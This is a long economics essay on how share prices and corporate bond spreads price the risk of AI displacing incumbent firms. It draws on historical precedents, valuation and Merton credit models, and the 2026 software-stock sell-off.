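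While only small companies use a new technology, its failure would hurt few people, and investors can offset the risk with other holdings. Once the whole economy seems likely to adopt it, a disappointment would make everyone poorer at once. Investors then want a higher return for holding any share, so share prices fall. If investors want an 8% return, an incumbent that earns $10 a share every year, forever, is worth $125 a share. If adoption raised its annual profits to $11 a share but investors now wanted 10%, the share would fall to $110 even though the company had become more profitable. The innovators' shares rise first, on good news about the technology, and then fall further than the incumbents' because they are more exposed to the new risk.

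In Greenwood and Jovanovic's model, incumbents lose value because they will earn less, while in Pástor and Veronesi's they lose value mostly because their cost of capital rises. An investor cannot tell which is happening from a falling share price alone.

Pástor and Veronesi compared their model with two episodes. In the first, the technology-heavy NASDAQ index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. NASDAQ's beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the rest of the market, doubled between 1997 and 2002, as the model predicts. The second episode was the railroad boom before the Civil War and the fall that followed. Railroad shares fell by 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell by 34%. Railroads' beta had risen from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856, but these estimates are imprecise because the early data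 include so few shares. A banking panic in 1857 also makes it hard to attribute the fall to the technology.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, raise a serious objection to the model. They reran it with the original code and found that the boom and bust in prices depends on companies having a single, fixed date on which to adopt the technology or reject it for good. Close to that date, a small piece of good news can change the decision from permanent rejection to immediate adoption, and perceived risk jumps. If companies can adopt at any time, each piece of good news brings the expected adoption date only a little closer. Risk then rises gradually, and the innovators' share prices rise throughout.

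The dot-com crash does not fit the mechanism either. The mechanism requires prices to fall while the innovators' profits are still improving, but Gutierrez and Ready found that profitability collapsed along with prices. Among companies held by five AI-focused funds, they found profitability and share prices rising together up to December 2025. They think that if AI shares crash, a rising chance of economy-wide adoption is unlikely to be the reason. Their evidence covers the likely winners from AI and does not show how investors price the companies AI might displace.

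### US newspapers

For most of the twentieth century, US local newspapers could charge high prices for advertising because local businesses had few other ways to reach their customers. Online advertising gave those businesses an alternative. *Disruption and credit markets* (Becker and Ivashina, 2019) calls Google's stock market listing in August 2004 a "warning shot" for the creditors of local newspapers. US newspaper advertising revenue fell by about half between 2005 and 2010 (Kamarck and Gabriele, cited in Becker and Ivashina, 2019).

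Shareholders reacted first. Shares in Gannett, the largest US newspaper publisher, fell from about $90 in early 2004 to about $60 at the end of 2005, when the industry's advertising revenue had barely begun to decline. They were below $40 by the end of 2007 and briefly below $3 in March 2009, near the bottom of the financial crisis. This sequence fits Greenwood and Jovanovic's account better than the events of the 1970s do, because here the technology and the firms it harmed are easy to identify.

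Some lenders were much slower to react. In December 2007, with advertising already falling, the investor Sam Zell completed a buyout of Tribune, the publisher of the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Los Angeles Times*. The deal paid the old shareholders $34 a share in cash and left the company with about $13 billion of debt. Tribune filed for bankruptcy in December 2008 and came out at the end of 2012 with its senior lenders as the main owners. They took much of their repayment in shares of the reorganized company, so their recovery depended on the value of a shrinking newspaper and television business.

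By January 2009, lenders were charging even a stronger publisher far more. The New York Times Company borrowed $250 million from the Mexican businessman Carlos Slim at about 14% a year. Three points of that were payment-in-kind interest, which is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. Credit was scarce for almost every company that month, so only part of the rate reflected fears about newspapers. The company repaid the loan in 2011, more than three years early.

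Debt, the recession and the internet all hurt newspaper companies. For example, two newspapers might each have $100 million of revenue and $80 million of operating costs, with one paying $5 million a year in interest and the other, after a buyout, paying $16 million. If both lose $10 million of advertising and cut costs by $4 million, each has $14 million left before interest. The first still makes a profit, but the second cannot pay its lenders, so at this stage debt determines which one defaults. If revenue falls to $50 million, both need to cut costs by more than a third just to break even before interest, and debt relief would not bring back the lost advertising.

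Tribune's quick collapse is therefore better evidence of the buyout's effects than of the internet's, which show more clearly in the industry's decline over the next decade. Becker and Ivashina's results fit this interpretation, since the increase in defaults associated with disruption was largest, in absolute terms, among highly indebted companies.

Companies can also default and then recover. Becker and Ivashina show that United, Delta, American and Northwest lost market share to Southwest and JetBlue before they defaulted. Bankruptcy let United, Delta and American cut their debts and labour costs, and all three are still among the largest US airlines. The low-cost airlines ran the same aircraft more cheaply, in ways that incumbents could partly copy. Reducing debt was much less useful to newspapers because they faced a cheaper and better-targeted substitute for their main source of income.

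### What carries over to AI

Becker and Ivashina found the strongest link between disruption and defaults about two years after the five-year period over which they measured new entry. If AI follows the same pattern, a low default rate among software companies in 2026 is weak evidence that their loans are safe. Fairly small companies with heavy debt did badly in earlier disruptions, and the same will probably be true with AI. Many of the software companies that private equity firms bought in 2021 fit that description.

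Venture capital and IPO figures may work less well as warning signs for AI. They count new companies within an industry, so they can miss competitors from outside it. Google competed with newspapers without being in their industry, and an AI developer can take customers from study-help companies and translation agencies in the same way. The figures also don't count a customer that uses a coding agent to build its own tool. Large AI developers can raise money privately for years, so an indicator based on recent IPOs would detect them late.

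Today's incumbents also have better access to AI than many of their predecessors had to earlier technologies. Hobijn and Jovanovic's explanation depends on large companies resisting computers. Software vendors can use the same AI tools as their challengers, which should help some of them keep their customers, though their margins may still fall.

The bond evidence is also a poor guide to how much creditors will recover. Private credit funds' senior loans rank ahead of bonds, but a software company's value lies mostly in its code and customer contracts rather than in assets such as aircraft, which other airlines still want when their owner goes bankrupt.

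Speed may be the largest difference between AI and earlier technology shocks. Newspapers lost half their advertising revenue in five years, and the airlines in Becker and Ivashina's study lost ground over a decade or more. New questions on Stack Overflow fell by more than 99% in about four years, although most business software is harder to abandon than Stack Overflow.

A faster shock can turn a safe loan into a bad one even if the company eventually loses no more revenue than it would in a slower one. Suppose the companies in the stock-market example owe $600 million, due in five years, and their owners withdraw the profits each year. If the technology halves profits after ten years, the companies will still be worth about $690 million when the debt falls due. They can probably refinance it, though on worse terms, because the loan-to-value ratio will have risen from 60% to 87%. If the technology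 halves profits after three years, the companies will be worth $500 million when the debt falls due, and the lenders will be short by $100 million, a sixth of what they are owed.

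## Share prices and the cost of equity

Unlike a loan, a share has no maturity date, so even a distant threat can lower its price today. The price falls if investors expect the company to earn less, or if they require a higher return for holding its shares. Only a higher required return raises the cost of equity, the shareholders' part of a company's cost of capital.

### Lower expected profits or a higher required return

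A simple formula for the value of a company's shares keeps the two causes apart:

value = C / (r − g + h)

C is this year's cash flow to shareholders, and r is the return they require. The cash flow grows at rate g as long as the company keeps its customers, and h is the displacement hazard, the chance per year that the company loses them for good. The formula assumes that these rates never change and that displacement leaves shareholders with nothing.

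Suppose C is $10 million, r is 9% and g is 3%. With no risk of displacement, the shares are worth $167 million. If investors start to expect a 5% hazard, the value drops to $91 million, although current profit and the 9% required return are unchanged. If they instead see no hazard but start to require an 11% return, the value drops to $125 million because the cost of equity has risen.

An analyst who saw the $91 million price but overlooked the hazard would conclude that investors require a 14% return. Shareholders do earn 14% in a year when nothing goes wrong (11% in cash and 3% in growth). But they also face a 5% chance each year of losing everything, which brings their expected return back to 9%. Treating 14% as the required return is the same mistake as treating the promised yield on a risky loan as its expected return.

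The difference matters when the company wants to invest. A new product that is safe from AI, costs $100 million and brings in a steady $10 million a year is worth $111 million at a required return of 9% but only $91 million at 11%. The company would therefore drop the project if its cost of equity rose to 11%, but not if the hazard threatened only its old product.

Investors can rarely tell from the price alone why a share has fallen. If displacement halved the cash flow instead of ending it, a 5% hazard would give a value of $129 million, about the same as the value after a two-point rise in r. The required return can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. On December 1, 2026, traders saw a nearly 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates by a quarter of a point that month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). If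 r rose permanently by a quarter of a point, the $167 million company would lose about $7 million in value.

### The software sell-off of 2025 and 2026

Software shares peaked in the autumn of 2025. StockCharts' *The Claude Crash* reports that IGV, an exchange-traded fund that holds about 110 software companies, fell 28%, from almost $118 in September to below $85 in early February 2026. Investors were worried about Oracle's heavy borrowing to build data centers as well as about displacement. The company lost nearly half its value between October 29 and February 5, according to Analytics Insight's *US Software Stocks Slide as AI Tools Raise Concerns Over Business Models*.

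The fall steepened when AI developers released products that overlapped with those of software companies. Herbert (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, points to Anthropic's tools for legal, sales and marketing work, while Struta (2026) points to new coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Finviz's *The software crash in numbers*, IGV fell for seven trading days in a row and lost 16%, leaving 100 of its 110 companies down for the year.

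Later announcements brought more selling. After Anthropic unveiled its Claude Mythos model, the S&P 500 software and services index was down 25.5% for the year, according to Market Traders Daily's *AI Disruption Jitters Return* (2026). On April 9, IGV closed at its lowest level since November 2023, down more than 27% for the year. An index of software-as-a-service companies had lost almost 40%, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026).

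Estimates of the losses depend on the start date and the companies included. Fortune's *Trillion dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (2026) put the loss on shares in an iShares software fund at almost $1 trillion over seven days. The figure in Dow Jones' *The $1.6 Trillion Meltdown That Swept Through Software Stocks* dates from February 27. IGV was then down nearly 23% for the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Speculation That AI Will Eat Software Companies, Let’s Clear It Up* (2026), published three days later. If losses grew in proportion to IGV's fall, they reached about $1.9 trillion by April 9. The often-repeated total of nearly $2 trillion is therefore plausible for the low point but would be wrong for later in the year.

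The recovery began in late June. The S&P index then had its best quarter since 2020, and by October 6 it was up 5% for the year, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that one software fund gained 41% from April to October 13.

Better profit forecasts explain only a small part of this rise. At the end of March, analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow by 13.8% in 2026, and by October they expected 20.6%. This raised expected 2026 earnings by about 6%, while the S&P index rose about 41% from its level after the Mythos announcement. The price investors paid per dollar of expected 2026 earnings (the earnings multiple) must therefore have risen by about a third.

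In terms of the formula, investors must have lowered r or h, or raised g. Quite small changes are enough. In the example with no hazard, adding 2.1 percentage points to r or h lowers the price by 26%, about as much as the index fell between late January and April.

In November, investors turned against the makers of AI chips, and the Nasdaq 100 index fell to more than 20% below its peak. Software held up better. By November 26, the S&P 500's software companies as a group were only slightly down for the year, though individual companies' returns varied widely. Herbert reports that among security companies, CrowdStrike had gained 72% and Palo Alto Networks 89%. Salesforce, which sells customer databases, and Adobe, which sells design software, had each lost more than 30%, and the tax and accounting software company Intuit had lost 58%.

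### Why displacement risk might raise the required return

It makes sense for investors to require a higher expected return for displacement risk only if many companies fail together, at a time when investors are already worse off. An investor with shares in a hundred companies, each with an independent 5% chance of being displaced each year, can expect to lose about five a year and can allow for those losses by paying less for the shares, without requiring a higher expected return.

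Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012), in *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns*, argue that a wave of innovation can make the economy richer and existing shareholders poorer. New companies take profits from old ones, and much of the gain goes to founders whose companies do not exist yet, so today's investors cannot buy a stake in advance. Shares in growing companies that take part in the innovation offer some protection, so investors accept a lower return on them. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2020), in *Left Behind*, reach a similar result from the fact that innovators share little of their gains and risks with other households.

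The effect can be large even when every investment pays the same on average. In the example below, there is a 10% chance that new companies take over within a year. Investors would value money more if that happened, because their other income would have fallen, so they price each investment as if the chance were 20%.

| Investment | Pays if new companies take over | Pays otherwise | Average payment | Price today | Expected return |
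|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bond | $104 | $104 | $104 | $100.00 | 4.0% |
| Share in an incumbent | $50 | $110 | $104 | $94.23 | 10.4% |
| Share in an innovator | $140 | $100 | $104 | $103.85 | 0.1% |

The incumbent has to offer investors an expected return about ten percentage points higher than the innovator does. Most of this gap would disappear if investors could own enough of the future winners, because they would not become poorer when those firms took over the market.

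*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) applies the idea to AI. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied a short outline, and AI agents built the model and wrote most of the paper. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in what AI can produce. In the main example, the singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Most of the gain goes to the owners of private AI companies. Households cannot buy into those companies, so they buy listed AI shares as partial insurance.

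With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, listed AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times. With a 0.1% chance, the multiples are 10.4 and 9.8. The gap narrows if some singularities end in human extinction, because AI shares can't insure investors against that. These settings are illustrative, and AI shares could also be expensive because investors expect fast profit growth.

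The model may help explain why AI shares are expensive, but it does not explain why software shares fell. In the model, non-AI companies pay 20% more in dividends after a singularity. They shrink only as a share of the economy, and their price rises as the singularity becomes more likely. A software company that loses its customers would be much worse off.

### Tests of whether investors demand a premium

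Borri and colleagues also tested whether their measure of AI exposure predicts later share returns. The fifth of companies whose shares had moved most closely with AI use beat the bottom fifth by 0.60 percentage points a week, or 0.53 after adjusting for standard risk factors. Much of the gap remained after they controlled for chip companies' returns.

A gap of 0.60 points a week is more than 30% a year, several times the margin by which US shares have historically beaten safe government debt. That seems too large to be the return investors required for bearing risk. The gap is also the opposite of what the insurance theory implies, which is that the likely winners from AI should earn *less* on average.

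The most likely explanation is that AI advanced faster than investors expected during the 28 months that the data cover. The winners' shares would then have done well even if investors had required a low return on them, just as insurance pays out when the insured event happens. Borri and colleagues allow for this possibility. The gap was larger around major model releases, but it was still 0.34 points a week when they excluded those weeks. Changing expectations could also explain the remaining gap, because news about AI arrives in other weeks too.

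The paper reports no significant gap in emerging markets, and none for companies' exposure specifically to the growth of AI agents, although agents worried software investors most. The industries whose shares did worst when AI use grew were health and non-durable consumer goods, so a low score on this measure does not mean that AI is about to replace a company's software. The data end in the month when software shares hit their low.

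*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tracks news about four kinds of AI risk using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025. Only shares sensitive to news about misinformation earned a reliable premium, of about half a percentage point a month, though that news was mostly about AI laws and policy.

Shen found no reliable premium for exposure to news about social, economic and environmental harm, the category that includes job losses. This is weak evidence against a displacement premium, because the category also includes the energy use of data centers, which may affect quite different companies, and because workers losing jobs is not the same as companies losing customers.

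*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined share prices in the three days around February 24, 2026, when investors were reacting to news about AI agents. It compared companies that supply older technology services with financial companies that depend on such services. Adjusted for movements in the wider market, the suppliers' average return was close to zero, and the financial companies' was more negative. If investors had just learned that AI would displace the suppliers, the suppliers' shares would probably have done worse than the financial companies'. But there were only eight suppliers, and investors may have marked them down earlier, since software shares had already been falling for weeks.

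None of these tests measures the return that investors require from companies AI could displace. A rise in incumbents' cost of equity is a reasonable prediction from theory, but nobody has yet shown that it happened in 2026.

### Overreaction or foresight

One argument that investors overreacted is that they sold shares in so many different kinds of companies. 24/7 Wall St. described the selling as indiscriminate, affecting gaming, trucking, brokerage and security software companies. Salesforce, CrowdStrike, Unity and ServiceNow had all reported better earnings than analysts expected, but by March 2 their shares had fallen between 21% and 59% since the start of the year.

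CrowdStrike is the clearest example. Its shares were down 21% for the year in early March and up 72% in late November, more than doubling in between. Some of that rise came from later events, as fear of AI-driven break-ins led companies to spend more on security. Even so, investors had sold a company that gained from AI along with companies that AI threatened.

By August, Henriques (2026) was calling the episode a misguided panic in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* and naming Salesforce among the companies thriving with AI. Three months later, Salesforce shares were still down more than 30% for the year.

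Dubach (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*, raises a different objection, that investors were betting both that spending on AI would fail to pay and that AI would replace software. Both can be true. If AI developers compete fiercely, their tools can become so cheap that customers drop their old software while the developers still earn a poor return. Dubach argues more convincingly that investors in the sell-off treated deeply embedded business systems too much like simple interfaces.

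The sell-off in software shares may have reflected foresight, because share prices can fall well before a company's results do, as Gannett's shareholders found. Good results at a software company in early 2026 did not rule out serious trouble in 2029. The strategist Michael O'Rourke told Fortune in February that he did not consider the sell-off an overreaction.

The recovery does not settle the argument either, because investors may just have decided that the threat would come later. In the example, a 5% hazard that starts now gives a value of $91 million. If the same hazard starts in five years, the value is about $111 million, more than a fifth higher, even though investors expect the eventual threat to be just as great. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, told Jose that the collapse had not happened nearly as fast as some on Wall Street had expected.

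Companies whose shares have not recovered, such as Intuit and Adobe, are the best evidence that investors showed foresight. A general panic should have faded for them as it did for the security companies. Investors also still punish weak forecasts. On December 1, shares of the data-security company Rubrik fell by more than 13% despite good quarterly results, because its guidance disappointed investors. But a disappointing forecast can have many causes, and Xinhua's account does not connect this one to AI.

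Overreaction seems the better explanation for the breadth of the selling and for much of the fall in security software. For Intuit, Adobe and Salesforce, the question is open. Later data could help to separate three explanations:

| Why prices fell | Customers lost by the companies whose shares fell most | Later returns for the group, counting companies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Investors foresaw displacement | More than at similar companies whose shares fell less | Normal |
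| Investors required a higher return | About as many as at similar companies | A few points a year above normal, for years |
| Investors overreacted | About as many as at similar companies | Well above normal until prices recover |

A lasting rise in the required return would add only a few points a year, so it cannot explain a gain of 41% in about six months. A temporary rise could explain it, because if r rose by two points and then came back down, the shares in the example would fall by a quarter and then gain a third.

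A general change in investors' appetite for risk is a less likely cause, because chip and software shares moved in different directions. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) describes investors moving money out of chips and into software in early July. Software again held up better than chips in November.

A proper test would match each of the companies whose shares fell most between January and April 2026 with a company that had similar growth, debt and valuation beforehand but whose shares fell less. It would then compare how many customers each group kept, how much those customers paid and how many new customers each group won. Revenue forecasts for 2029 or 2030 would be more informative than those for 2026, since few people expected AI to destroy that year's earnings.

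Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that software shares may not face their real test until late 2027, once new data centers have made AI coding tools stronger competitors. By then, many customers who signed three-year contracts in 2024 will also have decided whether to renew.

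## Corporate bond spreads

A company's bond prices can help show why investors have marked down its shares, because bondholders are exposed to heavy losses but do not benefit from large gains.

### Why uncertainty can help shareholders and hurt lenders

*On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (Merton, 1974) treats a company's shares and debt as options on the value of the whole business. Suppose a business is worth $100 million today and owes its lenders a single payment of $60 million in five years. If the business is worth more than $60 million then, the shareholders repay the debt and keep the rest. If it is worth less, they hand the business over to the lenders and owe nothing more. Their shares work like a call option, the right to buy something at a fixed price.

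The lenders are in the same position as someone who owns a safe bond and has sold a put option, which gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price. In effect, they have promised to buy the business from the shareholders for $60 million, whatever it is worth. If it is worth $45 million, they lose $15 million.

Options become more valuable when the range of possible outcomes widens. Greater uncertainty therefore helps the shareholders, who own an option, and hurts the lenders, who have sold one. In Merton's model, the credit spread is:

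spread = −(1/T) × ln[N(d₂) + (V ÷ Fe^(−rT)) × N(−d₁)]

d₁ = [ln(V/F) + (r + σ²/2)T] ÷ (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

V is the value of the business today, F the amount it owes, T the number of years until the debt is due and r the safe interest rate. Asset volatility, σ, measures how much the value of the business varies from year to year. N(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

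The square brackets contain the debt's value as a share of what it would be worth if it were safe. With a safe rate of 4% and volatility of 25%, N(d₂) is 0.839 and the second term, which reflects what lenders would recover after a default, is 0.123. Together they make the debt worth about 96% as much as a safe bond, and over five years the shortfall amounts to a spread of 0.77% a year.

| Case | Value of business ($m) | Asset volatility | Shares ($m) | Debt ($m) | Spread |
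|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 25% | 52.7 | 47.3 | 0.77% |
| More uncertainty | 100 | 35% | 56.1 | 43.9 | 2.23% |
| Lower value | 70 | 25% | 26.0 | 44.0 | 2.20% |
| Both | 70 | 35% | 30.3 | 39.7 | 4.25% |

Raising volatility to 35% moves $3.3 million from the lenders to the shareholders. A fall in the value of the business to $70 million has almost the same effect on the spread, but it halves the value of the shares. An analyst who saw only a spread of 2.2% could not tell which had happened, but could tell from the share price. If both happen, shareholders and lenders are both worse off than at the start.

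Merton's model assumes that a company has only one debt, that it can default only when that debt falls due, and that its value never jumps. A software company that loses a large customer could run out of cash well before then. The model is therefore more useful for predicting whether a spread will widen or narrow than for predicting its exact size.

### What happened to bonds after ChatGPT

Shares in companies whose staff did work that AI could do rose after the release of ChatGPT, but their bonds fared worse than other companies' bonds. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, followed 10,245 US bonds from 800 non-financial companies between January 2021 and December 2024. They used the workforce score of Eisfeldt and colleagues and estimated:

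spread = β × (1 from January 2023, 0 before) × exposure + bond effect + month effect + controls

The bond effects remove lasting differences between bonds, and the month effects remove changes that affect all bonds. The controls include the company's debt, profitability and recent share returns. The coefficient β is the extra widening in spreads after 2022 for a company whose exposure is one standard deviation higher.

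The more reliable estimate is a widening of 6.2 basis points, because it includes the month effect and spreads in general were changing a lot. The most quoted estimate, nearly 8 basis points, leaves that effect out. The average spread fell from about 162 basis points before the release to 135 afterwards, but the more exposed companies did not get the full decrease. By the end of 2024, spreads for the most exposed fifth of companies were about 14 basis points above their earlier average, while those for the least exposed fifth were 27 below theirs.

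The effect of 6 basis points is small for a typical company, about 4% of the average spread, and close to the lower estimate of what bond investors charged in earlier disrupted industries. But nearly all of it came from financially weaker companies. The table shows how many basis points spreads widened in each half of the sample when Gandhi and colleagues split it by three measures of financial strength. One of these, distance to default, measures how far a company is from being unable to cover its debts.

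| Measure | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Credit rating | 13.3 | −2.4 |
| Volatility of the shares | 11.1 | −1.3 |
| Distance to default | 15.1 | −2.9 |

None of the figures for the stronger half is statistically distinguishable from zero. Merton's model predicts this pattern. In the example, raising volatility from 25% to 35% adds 1.5 percentage points to the spread when the business is worth $100 million, but 2.1 points when it is worth $70 million.

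Gandhi and colleagues estimate a spread widening of about 30 basis points for a company one standard deviation weaker than average on all three measures. That figure is probably too high because it adds effects from separate regressions on overlapping measures, which counts some of the same weakness more than once.

The effect was larger, at 20 to 23 basis points, for bonds that the company cannot repay early. These make up only about 6% of the observations, so the estimate may not apply to other bonds.

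Credit default swap prices also rose with exposure. These contracts pay out if a borrower defaults, so their price is a fairly direct measure of default risk. One-year swap prices rose by 7.4 basis points for each additional standard deviation of exposure, and three-year prices rose by 8.9. The gap between bond spreads and swap prices did not change significantly, which suggests that investors were worried about default and not just about finding buyers for their bonds.

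Gandhi and colleagues calculate that an extra 8 basis points on highly exposed companies' $1.74 trillion of outstanding bonds comes to $1.39 billion a year in interest. With the 6.2-basis-point estimate, it would be about $1.1 billion. Companies are not yet paying most of this, because the bonds in the sample have fixed interest rates and an average of 11 years left to run.

### Whether ChatGPT was the cause

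Two placebo tests support a link between AI exposure and wider spreads. When the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, the effect was close to zero. They also shuffled the exposure scores among companies 1,000 times, and the real estimate was larger than all 1,000 results. The widening is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the shuffling test would produce the same result if something else had hurt companies with many office workers after 2022.

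The month-by-month estimates suggest that something besides ChatGPT's release also widened spreads. Relative to August 2022, spreads at companies with one standard deviation more exposure were already 3.4 basis points wider in November, and the gap stayed between about 3.5 and 6 over the following year. Gandhi and colleagues count November as the month of the release, but ChatGPT came out on November 30, so nearly all of that month's trading took place before the public could use it. At least half of the eventual widening therefore seems to have happened before the release.

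The cause of that early widening is unclear. Industry-wide trouble is unlikely to explain it, because the effect was still 7.2 basis points when company-level data were compared within the same industry and month. Rising interest rates may have hurt exposed companies more than their competitors.

Later AI releases provide better evidence that AI affected spreads. The researchers compared spreads in the three months before and after each of five releases, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-4o in May 2024. On average, spreads widened by 1.1 to 2.4 basis points per standard deviation of exposure. The evidence supports a real effect of AI news, but a smaller one than the headline estimate of 8 basis points.

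### Uncertain restructuring or lost customers

Gandhi and colleagues think bondholders were worried about whether companies could reorganize their workforces around AI. In their model, the value of adopting AI is:

chance of success × present value of the payroll savings − cost of adoption

At the end of 2022, nobody knew any of these three quantities well. The model therefore adds a term to asset volatility:

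volatility = ordinary volatility + exposure × uncertainty about adoption

A rise of only about 0.7 percentage points in asset volatility would widen the spread by 8 basis points. Share option prices suggest that investors did expect more volatility. Implied volatility rose by 2.1 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, from an average of about 29%. Analysts also disagreed more about future earnings.

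The researchers also predicted that the extra risk would be mostly on the downside, but the evidence for this is weak. Options that pay out only after a large fall in the share price became more expensive, but their implied volatility rose by 1.9 points, about as much as that of ordinary options. Investors seem to have expected a wider range of outcomes in both directions, which would make shares more valuable and bonds less valuable.

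Expected payroll savings from AI could help bondholders, but their model excludes this effect because Merton's formula contains no growth rate for the business. The formula does contain the current value of the business, which investors will raise at once if they expect savings. In the example, an increase from $100 million to $110 million narrows the spread from 0.77% to 0.55%. Whether AI exposure widens or narrows a company's spread therefore depends on whether it adds more to uncertainty or to value.

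Zhang (2019), in *Labor‐Technology Substitution*, argues that the ability to automate can make a company safer by protecting it against recessions. A company with many routine jobs can wait until business is bad, when interrupting production costs little, and then replace staff with machines. Consistent with this, companies with more routine jobs than others in their industry invested more in machines and cut more of those jobs during downturns, and investors accepted lower expected returns on their shares.

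Zhang studied shares, but the same reasoning can apply to lenders if the savings are dependable. Suppose a company owes $60 million and a recession cuts the value of its business to $50 million. A proven machine that adds $8 million would raise the lenders' recovery from $50 million to $58 million. An untested AI system might be equally likely to add $25 million or destroy $15 million. It would add $5 million on average, but the lenders would get back either $60 million or $35 million, an average of $47.5 million. They would be better off without the system, while the shareholders, who would otherwise get nothing, would have an even chance of getting $15 million.

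Competition can also make automation a cost rather than a form of insurance. Research by Knesl, described by Alpha Architect (2023), found that companies hurt by advances in automation earned shareholders about 4% a year more, as compensation for risk. In that account, companies have to automate to keep up with their rivals, and customers get most of the savings. If generative AI works the same way, a high workforce score could mean high spending on new technology and little extra profit.

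These results do not show that bondholders expected companies to lose customers to AI, because the workforce score does not measure whether AI can replace a company's products. Share returns are also evidence against displacement as the main explanation. Among the companies with bonds in the study, monthly share returns after the release were 0.55 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of exposure. In Merton's model, this looks more like an increase in uncertainty about company value than a fall in that value.

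Another possible explanation is that lenders fear what managers may do if AI cuts costs, such as paying the savings out to shareholders or gambling on a reorganization. The spread effect was 10.2 basis points at companies whose chief executives had relatively little of their own wealth tied to the share price, and a statistically insignificant 2.5 at the others. It was also weaker at companies with stable institutional shareholders, who have more reason to monitor managers. These differences are easier to explain by how companies use AI than by customers leaving, since a chief executive's shareholding does little to stop customers from switching.

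The sample also contains few of the borrowers that worried lenders in 2026. The average bond had a rating of about BBB+, well within investment grade, and utilities accounted for more than a fifth of the observations. The study used share prices, so it excluded software companies that private equity firms own outright. The sample ends in December 2024, more than a year before the software sell-off.

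### Falling yields and wider spreads

AI news may change the safe yield as well as the spread. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines long-term yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on US government bonds typically fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point and stayed lower for weeks. Corporate yields also fell, and spreads did not change significantly.

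A company's yield can fall without the company becoming any safer. If the safe yield falls by 10 basis points and the company's spread widens by 6, its yield falls by 4 basis points even though lenders consider it riskier. Gandhi and colleagues cite the fall in corporate yields to support the idea that AI makes companies safer borrowers, but it is not good evidence for that.

In July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi extended their study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. They grouped the releases using Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where forecasters expected general AI sooner after 17 of the releases and later after the other 13. Government yields fell mainly around the 17. Spreads on investment-grade corporate bonds did not change significantly around those releases, but they widened around the other 13.

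Corporate bond spreads narrowed when AI progress looked faster, which suggests that, for large borrowers as a group, investors saw slower progress as a greater threat than displacement by AI. But this average may hide losses at particular companies. It also includes technology companies that need AI to succeed, and Andrews and Farboodi warn that news about those companies could be driving the result.

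Even the fall in government yields depends on which AI model releases a study includes. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models whose weights anyone can download. Yields rose by roughly 10 basis points around the typical release of this kind, and the combined effect of all the releases was hard to distinguish from zero. AI may have changed the risk-free part of companies' borrowing costs, but the evidence is too mixed to show in which direction.

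### The repricing of 2026

Spreads changed much more in early 2026 among companies with low credit ratings. MSCI's *Agentic AI Widens Tech Spreads, but Hardware Holds Firm* (2026) reports that spreads on high-yield bonds from information-technology companies had reached about 400 basis points by March 31. Communication services had similar spreads, and no other sector in the index had wider ones. MSCI attributes the change to fears of displacement after the release of new AI agents.

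Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* (2026) gives an average spread of 289 basis points for US high-yield bonds as a whole, about 110 less than for information technology. The gap is only approximate because the two figures probably come from different indexes and dates. If bondholders recover 40 cents on the dollar in a default and want the same risk premium as elsewhere, the gap implies that they expect the annual default rate to be almost two percentage points higher in information technology. Some of the gap may instead reflect a higher risk premium or heavier debts unrelated to AI.

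The differences within the sector make AI a more convincing explanation. Spreads widened most for IT consultancies, followed by interactive media companies. They also widened for application software, where companies with only one product or no data of their own came under pressure. Spreads narrowed for semiconductor and hardware companies. A general fall in demand for risky bonds would probably have widened spreads for all of these groups.

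Software shares fell sharply over the same months, so investors were marking down both shares and bonds, as happens in Merton's model when the business itself loses value. Fear of lost customers is therefore a better explanation for 2026 than for the period after ChatGPT's release. MSCI's figures end three months before software shares began to recover, so they do not show how much of the widening in spreads lasted.

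IT consultancies are a useful case because they sell their employees' time. If AI can do an employee's work, the consultancy can save on pay, but its customers can also stop buying the hours. For a business that charges by the hour, a high workforce score therefore also measures how much revenue is at risk.

Spreads on the largest technology companies' bonds are a poor guide to displacement, because those companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers. PIMCO's *What Would the Merton Model Say About AI Capital Spending* (May 2026) used Merton's model to explain why their shares had done better than their bonds. In the model, borrowing to make a bet with an uncertain payoff favors shareholders. By late July, their shares were falling over worries about AI spending. According to MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026), bondholders reacted much less, because most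 of these companies are financially so strong that default is very unlikely. Oracle, whose spreads were already higher than its peers', was the exception. As with a fall in its shares, a wider spread could mean investors fear that demand for AI will be strong enough to displace Oracle's business, or too weak to justify its borrowing for data centers.

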